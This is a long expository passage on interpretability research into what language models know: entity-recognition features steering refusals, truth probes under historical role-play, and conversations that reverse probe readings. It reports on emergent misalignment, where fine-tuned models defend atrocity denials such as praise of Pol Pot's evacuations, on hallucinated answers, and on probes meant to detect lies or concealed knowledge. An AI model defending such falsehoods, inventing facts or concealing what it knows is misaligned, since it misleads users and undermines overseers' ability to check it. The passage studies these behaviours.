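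Each **d** is a direction in the space of activations, each *a* measures how strongly that direction is present, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding **x** and the number of *a*'s above zero, so only a few directions are active on any one word. Many of these correspond to something a person can name. A feature is one such direction with its activation. To turn up feature *j*, researchers add a multiple of its direction, replacing **x** with **x** + *α***d**ⱼ.

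Ferrando and colleagues began with basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked Gemma 2, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about each one. If the model got at least two facts right, they counted the name as known, and if it got all of them wrong, they counted it as unknown. They discarded the names in between. For each feature they then calculated

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it,

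and the reverse for features of known names. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To avoid choosing a feature that worked only for basketball players, they took the one whose lowest score across the four categories was highest. The best features were in the middle layers of the network. In the 2B model, the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name feature was active on Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

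They then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma and asked 100 questions about unknown names. In the 2B model, turning up the unknown-name feature made the assistant decline to answer nearly all of them. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, this led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

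These pushes were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so they are stronger evidence that the feature can cause refusals than that it normally does. In a gentler test, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which also supports the claim that the feature normally causes them.

The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, yet one of those features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused a distinction the network already made. So the network itself recognises names, while declining to answer is largely a trait of the assistant character. A different character could presumably talk confidently about Batkin even though the network registered the name as unfamiliar, as the pickleball completion suggests.

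The same experiments also produced a false denial. Turning up the unknown-name feature made Gemma decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. The weights still contained the facts, but the intervention had reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. An active unknown-name feature therefore does not prove that the model lacks the information.

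### A familiar name with a missing fact

The default can also fail in the opposite direction. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of their colleagues, it said it could not confidently name one.

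Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, although more weakly than Jordan's did. These features suppressed the tendency to decline, and the assistant then had to produce a title. When the researchers turned the features down far enough, the assistant declined. It seems that the network recognised Karpathy and that this was enough for the assistant to answer a question about his papers. One wrong title doesn't rule out that the network had stored some of them.

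*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared name recognition with factual accuracy in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, using equal numbers of famous, obscure and invented names. Using activations from before the answer began, a probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. Factual accuracy was much lower and depended heavily on model size. The smallest model gave five fully correct answers out of five for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard that allowed omissions and truncated answers, the figures were 6 and 33. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly but add a world championship he never won.

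The activations also separated famous people from real but obscure ones almost perfectly. The signal reflects how familiar a name is to the network, so we can't use it to determine whether a person exists. An assistant with no information about a real village footballer is in much the same position as one asked about an invented player.

It is harder to find a signal for whether a particular answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that distinguished questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Brzezinka's probes reached 0.93 in one case but were inconsistent across models, and measuring disagreement between repeated samples often worked better.

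The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma, answering in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the familiarity features still affected its Arabic answers. The mechanism controls access to whatever the network has associated with a name, including mistakes.

### Assistants that ignore the signal

The Bielik models could internally distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones, but their answers almost never reflected this. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people. Only two were refusals, and one more was hedged. An unhedged answer from such a model is therefore no sign that it has the facts.

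*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives one reason why a signal may have no effect. It reports a direction in the activations that perfectly separated invented places from real ones, in questions such as one about the capital of "Norlandia". But this direction made the words of a refusal less likely, and a much larger part of the activations contributed to copying the invented name into the answer. In the Norlandia case, the network gave the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99%. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* similarly reports that Llama 3.1 8B has separate representations of whether a question has an answer and whether the model will decline to give one.

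As the hallucination benchmarks showed, some models guess much more readily than others. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying fame. Some often replied "unknown" when the person was obscure, while others always wrote a confident biography.

### Answers the network can rank but not produce

In *Inside-Out*, probes ranked some right answers first that the models never produced. To measure the whole gap between what a model says and what its activations contain, Gekhman and colleagues collected right and wrong answers to each question, gave every answer a score, and calculated

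*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

In the Volvo B58 example, the candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma would generate it put three pairs in the right order, so *K* was 3/8. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true, as in Kadavath's P(True), gave 5/8. The probe on Gemma's activations ordered all eight pairs correctly.

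Across three models, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data, so the probe could not have learned the answers from that data.

A correct internal ranking doesn't make the right answer easy to use. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. A system that answered only when a score was above 0.5 would have given no answer, even though the ranking was perfect. Using the probe to choose from 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

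### How far to trust a denial

Most of these internal measurements come from small open models. Outsiders can't see the activations of the largest commercial models, so the best recent evidence about those models comes from their replies. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three current models the names of 995 people with widely read Wikipedia pages, along with invented names matched for region and gender. They asked each model whether it recognised a specific person and told it not to guess.

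Their results let us calculate how far each reply should move the odds that a name is famous rather than invented:

| Model | Claims to recognise famous names | Claims to recognise invented names | "Yes" multiplies the odds by | "No" divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% | 18 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% | 5 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% | 7 | 57 |

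For Gemini and GPT, a denial is much stronger evidence than a claim to recognise someone. Some of the claims counted as false may refer to real people, because the researchers excluded only the names of fairly notable people from the invented names. The ratios also depend on how famous the tested people are. If they were obscure people instead of celebrities, a denial would be much weaker evidence that the network had stored nothing about them.

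An honest denial of this kind is evidence that a name is unfamiliar to the network. Recognising a name, however, does not guarantee that the network has a particular fact about the person. Claude, Gemini and GPT gave the right country for only 87–88% of the famous people they recognised, although some of these errors came from confusing citizenship with residence. For facts on little-read Wikipedia pages, failure to recall a fact is more often the problem than not having it. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Without written reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read. When a large model denies knowing an obscure fact, the denial may therefore be accurate in the sense that the model cannot recall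 the fact, even if the network encodes it.

The wording of a question can also change whether a model answers it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but answered that it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the same model answered that it did not know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Asking for the fact itself is therefore a useful way to check a model's claim that it does or does not know something.

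Some denials are not due to missing knowledge. An assistant might decline to give a phone number because the person is invented, or because the person is real and the number is private. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared matched questions of these two kinds in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Both kinds of refusal shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. A classifier trained to spot safety refusals also correctly identified 80–86% of the knowledge cases. An internal sign that the assistant is about to decline is therefore weak evidence of ignorance unless the examiner also looks at how the two kinds of refusal differ, which is clearest in the later layers. Ignorance is even harder to establish when the assistant may be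 deliberately concealing what it knows.

A model told to answer only from a given text can also say honestly that it cannot determine something its network has learned well. Wang and Song gave models sentences such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" and asked for the person's occupation according to the text alone. Claude and Gemini always answered that they could not determine it, although they recognised nearly all the famous names. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation in 17% of cases. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised this to 29%, while instead adding a reminder that the person might only share a famous name lowered it to zero.

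## Darwin in 1882: false beliefs stated in a historical role

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will assert false things as well as deny knowing true ones. For example, it may explain that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed filled all of space. The network almost certainly encodes the modern view that there is no aether. Playing Darwin might change only the words the model produces, or it might also change how the network represents the claim during the role. Repeated sampling can't show which of these happens.

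Sturgeon and colleagues looked for the difference in the activations, then checked how firmly the characters held to their statements. They used historical figures because it is hard to know what a fictional character, such as their example of Voldemort, is supposed to believe. The beliefs of educated people in 1882 are on record, and the network has reliably learned the modern answers.

### How a truth probe works

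A truth probe starts with statements that people have already labelled, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" (true) and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa" (false). Researchers then build it in three steps:

1. Run each statement through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer, usually at the last token. Information in these networks flows only forwards, so the activations at the first word can't reflect the rest of the sentence, while those at the last word can.
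2. Fit a logistic regression to the activations. For activations **x**, it computes a score *s* = **w** · **x** + *b* and turns this into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Fitting adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from memorising its examples.
3. Test the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting, preferably about a different subject.

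Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probes to 800 true and 800 false statements from a collection by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. To choose a layer, they repeatedly fitted a probe to all but one of the collection's datasets and tested it on the remaining one. At layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, the average AUROC was 0.85. They also took readings at layer 56 of that model and at layer 24 of a smaller one, Qwen 3 8B.

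Raw scores from different models are not comparable, because fine-tuning can stretch or shift the whole range. The researchers therefore converted them to a common scale:

calibrated score = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*),

where *F* is the mean raw score of false statements and *T* is the mean raw score of true ones. On this scale, 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one.

Suppose that *F* is −4 and *T* is 6 in the original model, and that the aether claim scores −1. Its calibrated score is (−1 + 4)/10 = 0.30. After fine-tuning, *F* is −3, *T* is 5 and the claim scores −0.2, which gives (−0.2 + 3)/8 = 0.35. The raw score has risen by 0.8, but the claim has moved only 0.05 of the way from the average falsehood to the average truth. Sturgeon and colleagues call this movement the lift. (The numbers here are invented, and a calibrated score of 0.35 does not mean that the network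 gives the claim a 35% chance of being true.)

### Fifteen characters

The experiment used ten historical figures, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a radio engineer of the 1930s. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of several kinds. Four of these kinds, with examples for Darwin, are:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
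| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood in the first row. Both are false and cover matching topics, so a difference between them should come from what the character would believe.

The researchers brought out each character in four ways. The lightest was a system prompt describing the person's identity, period, manner and limits of knowledge. The second began the conversation with up to 32 questions and answers that gave biographical facts in the first person but not the name. For the third, they fine-tuned the model on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character. The most thorough was Open Character Training, which starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview.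 A stronger model writes answers that follow the description, and training makes the original model more likely to produce answers like these than its own out-of-character ones. The original model then trains on descriptions of itself, written as the character.

To check that Llama had adopted the roles, the researchers asked it for details such as the character's name, birthplace and occupation. With the system prompt, Llama answered as the character every time, and after fine-tuning on in-character answers it did so 98% of the time. With the 32 biographical facts, it did so only half the time on average, nearly always for the famous people but never for some of the obscure ones.

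For comparison, the study included models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Jan Betley and colleagues had shown this with insecure code, and the main misaligned models in this study were fine-tuned on bad medical advice. After this training, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none. These models had no historical character to play, so the researchers tested them on 13 categories of statement, including denials of atrocities, praise for the people responsible, conspiracy theories and, as controls, plain geographical errors.

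### Small movements on the true–false scale

The table gives the main results for Llama. The last two columns come from the behavioural tests described below.

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

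The three movements are all on the calibrated scale, but they measure slightly different things. The +0.05 is the plain lift for falsehoods that the character's era believed. The +0.124 is how much further those falsehoods moved than falsehoods the era rejected. The +0.28 is the lift for the two categories that moved most, denial of atrocities and praise for those who committed them. The 56% and 82% cover all 13 categories. The order of the three movements is therefore more informative than their exact ratios.

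After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the era's false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for truths that the era accepted. The false beliefs had a lift of 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. Most of their distance from the average falsehood was therefore present before the model was given the Darwin role. The lift in Qwen was similar, at 0.04.

Open Character Training went further on Llama. At layer 56 its gap was +0.201, and scores also fell for modern truths that the era would have rejected. In conversation, the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. Fine-tuning on in-character answers produced neither shift in the layer-56 scores. This is some evidence that thorough character training changes more than what the character says, though scores for modern truths fell only with a probe refitted to each trained model,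 not with the original probe.

Emergent misalignment had the largest effect, although it wasn't designed to teach the model false history. The number of training examples didn't explain this. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Ada Lovelace characters on as many examples as the misaligned models had received, the characters defended their false beliefs at most 10% of the time, compared with 33–49% for the misaligned models. Training a Qwen model on insecure code also raised the scores of atrocity denials, but by less than training it on medical advice did (+0.23 compared with +0.41), and it produced less misaligned behaviour.

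The study also reports "protection gaps", which are on the raw scale and look much larger. On Llama they were +0.93 for fine-tuning on in-character answers, +0.86 for a system prompt, +0.56 for Open Character Training and +0.46 for the 32 biographical facts. Someone who mixed up the scales would conclude that ordinary fine-tuning had changed the network's view of the aether more than Open Character Training had.

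A protection gap can be positive even when the scores of the character's false beliefs fall. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement. Falsehoods that people of the era rejected fell by 1.88, and those they believed fell by 0.91, so the gap was −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. Statements that are true today and that the character would accept fell by 1.61. The role did affect the activations, since the scores of the character's own errors fell less than the others, but it was far from making the network treat those errors as true.

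### Does Darwin stand by the aether?

The two behavioural tests come from Slocum and colleagues, who proposed that a deep belief should carry over to related tasks, hold up when challenged and resemble ordinary knowledge in the model's activations. One challenge was a debate in which a second model used four turns to point out contradictions that a planted false fact would cause.

Sturgeon and colleagues used shorter versions. In the challenge test, they wrote a claim as the character's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model then decided whether the character defended the claim, withdrew it or hedged. In the reasoning test, they followed the claim with a question whose answer should depend on it, and the judge decided whether the answer fitted the claim.

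The fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the aether while staying in character, saying "I confess I am no physicist" and that the whole question was beyond his competence. A misaligned model had called Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities a reasonable logistical decision, and when challenged, it repeated the claim.

Darwin may have backed down partly because the system prompt described him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. But modesty should affect true claims as well. Across the 15 characters, the fine-tuned models defended truths accepted in the character's era 65% of the time, the era's false beliefs 14% of the time, and falsehoods the era rejected only 0.5% of the time. The characters gave up their false beliefs much more readily than their true ones, which suggests that the network's own information affected what they would defend.

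The 56% for misaligned models is harder to interpret. These models defended their false claims more often than true ones (35%), so they were not simply defending every claim. But they also defended harmless factual errors at high rates, even though the probe scores for those errors had barely changed. Across the 13 categories, those with the largest increases in probe score were not reliably the ones the models defended most. Much of this behavior seems to be a general tendency to defend false claims, which can develop without the activations coming to resemble those for true statements.

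Probe scores are also only weakly related to behaviour for single statements. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the probe score of each of 1,800 era-believed claims with whether the model defended that claim when challenged. The average correlation within a character was *r* = 0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether a claim was defended. Models defended about 7% of claims whose score was one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those one standard deviation above it, but the relationship is too weak to predict whether Darwin will defend a particular claim when questioned.

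This figure also has a technical problem. The researchers fitted the probe to plain text but applied it to text in chat format. In that format, it still separated true from false statements at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but did no better than chance around layer 30. The correlation of 0.21 and the +0.124 for Open Character Training both come from layer 30. The Open Character Training result has a larger counterpart at layer 56, but the correlation has no counterpart there.

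### What else the probe could be measuring

All of this assumes that a truth probe responds to truth, or at least to what the network treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that it may respond to something that correlates with truth in the examples. They rebuilt an earlier probe on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where it classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. When they negated statements like these, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%.

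Better examples can fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the difficulty is more general. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and nearly all true statements of that kind are also commonly believed, easy to check and present in textbooks. A probe for any of those properties would pass the usual tests. One might hope to find truth by its logic instead, since a statement and its negation should get probabilities that add up to 1. But if *x* is a statement, then

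P(*x* is true and commonly believed) + P(*x* is false or not commonly believed) = 1,

so "true and commonly believed" satisfies the rule just as well as "true" does. When they trained probes to satisfy it without any labels, the probes were coherent but only 50–57% accurate. Many had simply learned which sentences contained a negation.

Darwin's aether is an awkward case because it sounds like science and was once asserted in many respectable books. If the probe measures plausibility, its readings show how plausible the aether sounds coming from Darwin, and are weak evidence of whether the network treats it as true.

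Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer several controls, including a comparison with rejected falsehoods. Before the model was given any role, believed and rejected falsehoods had similar raw scores (−1.10 and −0.97), so the believed ones did not start with an advantage. Truths accepted in the era averaged +0.41.

They also trained a separate probe to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. Its direction in the activations had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's, as expected of two random directions. The truth probe was therefore not measuring what the character would endorse. For Open Character Training, they removed the separate probe's direction from the activations and recalculated the gap. 61% of the gap remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen.

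In another control, the researchers replaced the 32 biographical facts with facts about other characters or with unrelated encyclopaedia material, such as facts about Antarctica. On Llama at layer 30, the protection gap was +0.88 with the correct biography, +0.67 with facts about other characters and +0.33 to +0.36 with encyclopaedia facts. More than a third of the effect therefore appeared without any character. On Qwen, only the correct biography gave a positive gap.

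These checks rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the truth probe actually detects the character's opinions, but it could still be detecting some other property that correlates with truth. Slocum and colleagues found that their most persuasive system prompts made ordinary truth probes classify most of the false facts as true and the correct ones as false, yet the models often abandoned the false facts when challenged. Those prompts contained arguments for a particular fact, while the Darwin prompt only describes a man, which may be why it changed the probe's readings less. Still, a probe can classify a statement as true because of what was just asserted in the conversation.

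In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues published a more direct test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a Ptolemaic astronomer, a Victorian who blames disease on bad air and a chemist who believes in phlogiston. The models wrote the false answers themselves, whereas Sturgeon's team had placed the false statements in the user's message.

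A probe could do well on such data by detecting the system prompt, since the astronomer's answers are false and the assistant's are true. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the same astronomer prompt. With this change, the AUROC of one earlier probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44. A probe in the style of Marks and Tegmark, fitted to plain statements, did poorly in both conditions, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.61.

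Three further tests set truth against a property that usually accompanies it, and gave the Marks-style probe very different scores:

- In a quiz that rewarded wrong answers, the wrong answer became more likely than the right one. The probe still preferred the right one, with an AUROC of 0.98.
- A character called Nora privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13. The probe reached 0.62 when it had to rank 42 above 13.
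- The instructions demanded square brackets, and the right answer came in round ones. The probe scored 0.07, so it nearly always ranked a wrong answer in the correct format higher.

The main problem for this probe, then, was obedience to instructions rather than mere likelihood. The result doesn't transfer directly to Sturgeon's readings, because the training examples and the layer were different. But it does show that a probe built in much the same way can score a statement as true because it follows the prompt, and following a prompt to be Darwin means giving Darwin's opinions.

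von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a new probe to examples in which the instructions demanded the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience pulled apart. It passed all three tests, as it was designed to, and reached 0.98 on the characters' answers both with the original prompts and with the shared one. Even while Llama is set up to play a Ptolemaic astronomer, its activations distinguish the Earth going round the Sun from the reverse. This is better support for the view that role-play leaves the network's information in place than the earlier probes could give. The conversations were only one turn long, however, and readings can change much more as a role continues.

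The new probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone could forecast well by reversing his tips, but those forecasts wouldn't be the uncle's beliefs, because he still invests according to his own. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief representation to be used by the model, as well as accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects. Behavioural tests address whether the model uses the information, so a probe reading needs to be paired with a test like the challenge to Darwin.

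### Asking the assistant about the aether

A much easier way to find out whether the network encodes the modern view is to ask the assistant, in a new conversation that doesn't mention Darwin, whether light needs an aether. Von Klinski and colleagues used this method to decide what counted as a lie. They asked each question five times with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and kept only those that the assistant answered correctly. This left 1,486 questions on which the assistant gave the right answer and the character contradicted it. Since the researchers selected for this pattern, the number doesn't show how often the method works. But for each of these questions, the assistant's answers show that the character's error did not come from missing knowledge in the network.

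To find out what a model knows, we have to question it outside its role as well as outside the conversation. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a child's visits to a series of doctors and paused between visits to question each doctor privately. When they asked the psychiatrist why nobody had ordered a strep test, it answered that psychiatrists don't do strep tests. Private questioning is a good way to learn what the character believes, but it shows little about what the network knows, since the network could discuss strep tests well when playing a paediatrician.

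Levinstein and Herrmann caution that no prompt, even one addressed to the assistant, gets outside the "language game" to what a model really thinks. This matters little for questions about nineteenth-century physics, because the assistant's training rewards correct answers and anyone can check them. Its answers to questions about the model itself are riskier to rely on. In *Did You Lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B whether it had hidden goals or had learned to conceal things. It falsely confessed on 17–27% of the questions, depending on the question set.

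The method also requires an assistant that the examiner can question. If a system prompt produced Darwin, the examiner can delete the prompt and question the assistant on the same weights. Open Character Training changes the weights, so a new conversation may produce Darwin again, or an assistant with some of his opinions. The examiner could question the original Llama instead, but its answers would be evidence about a different network.

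## Two models arguing about consciousness: when internal readings follow the role

Giving a model the role of Darwin barely moved its truth-probe readings, but a few turns of conversation can reverse them. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B process a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which copy the model was playing. If a probe directly measured what the network knows, that knowledge would have changed with every message, although the weights stayed the same.

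### Scoring both answers to a question

The researchers used two kinds of yes-or-no question. General questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, have answers that should not depend on the conversation. Topical questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), are about the subject of the conversation. In each set, the factual answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so a probe could not succeed by favouring one word.

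They put every question to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the assistant had just given that answer. They recorded the activations at the answer word and fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the general questions, keeping the rest for testing. This method gives a reading for both answers, including the one the model would not have chosen.

A margin score summarises the readings:

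margin = Σ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score, *q*ᵢ is a question, *a*ᵢ⁺ is its factual answer and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the other answer. Suppose that "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, it still adds 5, because the shift cancels out. If the two scores change places, it adds −5. A negative total means that the probe now places the false answers further towards "factual" than the true ones. (These numbers are invented.)

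### Opposite day

As a warm-up, the researchers fitted a probe to questions asked with no earlier conversation, then told Gemma it was opposite day and it should answer accordingly. In the rest of the script, the assistant claims that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as it should if the model was following the instruction. The probe's margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the two examples. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

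Three turns of playing opposite day could hardly have erased the network's knowledge of science. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned to detect the answer the assistant is supposed to give. Post-training usually makes that the true answer, so ordinary questions can't separate the two. They therefore refitted the probe to general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were factually correct. The refitted probe had to prefer the true answer even when the instructions called for the false one, and they used it for all the conversations that follow. von Klinski and colleagues later built their own probe on the same principle.

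### Chakras, consciousness and a change of sides

Besides the debate, the researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
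|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe readings followed the same pattern. The margin stayed roughly stable for general facts but became negative for topical questions in both conversations. Philosophers could dispute the answer key for the questions about machine consciousness, but the questions about chakras have less ambiguous answers, and their margin also became negative.

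When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the readings changed in much the same way as when they replayed replies written by someone else.

The change was also partly reversible. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user asks the assistant to review its replies and the assistant criticises them. The topical margin recovered considerably but did not rise above zero. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, yet Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

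Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed them, and a story about a conscious language model, also called Gemma, changed them more. False claims in the text were evidently not enough to reverse the readings. It seems to matter that the assistant makes the claims in earnest, although the stories and conversations also differed in content.

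Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but the researchers could not test it on consciousness because it got only 52.2% of those questions right before any conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a deeper change in the model's knowledge. The debate supports this interpretation, since it is hard to see how stored knowledge could disappear and return each time the speaker changes. A new conversation also restores the original answers without any change to the weights. A reversed reading late in a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the fact.

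It is less clear whether the probe's direction affects what the model says. The main readings came after the answer word, too late to have caused it. In a separate test, the researchers found a direction just before the answer and pushed the activations along it. This made Gemma say "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation.

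### Why did Darwin's readings barely move?

Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that role-play mostly leaves a model's representation of truth in place. Their study differs from the conversation study in so many ways that the two results may not conflict. The single-turn role-play experiment by von Klinski and colleagues helps narrow down which differences matter.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
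|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
| How the model got its role | System prompt, biographical answers or fine-tuning | One-sentence system prompt | Several turns of conversation |
| Where they took the reading | End of a statement in the user's turn | End of the assistant's answer | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn |
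| Topics | Errors of a historical period | Errors of 15 characters, some fictional | AI consciousness, chakras |
| Probe's training data | Plain statements | Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | Questions with and without opposite day |
| Result | Small movements | True answers still ranked above false ones | Topical readings reversed |

It could matter whose turn the reading comes from, because the assistant has not asserted a statement that appears in the user's turn. Sturgeon and colleagues write that moving the statements to the assistant's turn did not significantly change their results, but the appendix they cite gives no figures for such a test. Von Klinski and colleagues provide better evidence. They read the assistant's answers on the same Gemma model whose readings reversed in the conversations. Their new probe still separated true answers from false ones,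 with an AUROC of 0.900 when both followed the same character prompt. It did worst on a British wizard from the Harry Potter books (0.693). So neither using Gemma nor reading from the assistant's turn is enough to produce a general reversal.

The choice of probe can be enough to make a reading follow the role. On those same Gemma answers, an earlier honesty probe by Zou and colleagues scored 0.982 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.201 when both followed the character's. But poor training data can't fully explain the results from the conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on cases where the instructions called for a false answer. This training worked for the single-turn characters but not for the chakras conversation.

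Length alone doesn't explain the difference either. An opposite-day conversation reversed a probe's readings in three turns, while 32 questions and answers about a historical figure's life had only a modest effect. However, those answers did not argue for the aether.

The network may also have learned the right answers less firmly for some topics than for others, and less firmly learned answers may be easier to reverse. Before any conversation, Gemma got 99% of the general questions right, but only 77.8% of those about chakras.

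These results could be reconciled if readings on a subject reverse once the assistant's side of the conversation has seriously asserted false claims about it. This is an inference, and nobody has tested it directly. It would explain why the debate readings changed with the speaker, why general facts stayed stable and why stories had little effect. A system prompt that merely describes Darwin would not be enough to reverse the readings. But this doesn't explain every case, because some of Slocum and colleagues' persuasive system prompts also reversed the readings of ordinary truth probes before the assistant had said anything.

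To test it, researchers could ask the same questions about the aether and chakras after four different contexts on both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B:

- a system prompt that describes Darwin
- a long conversation in which Darwin defends the aether
- an equally long conversation in which he talks only about barnacles
- a story in which he defends the aether

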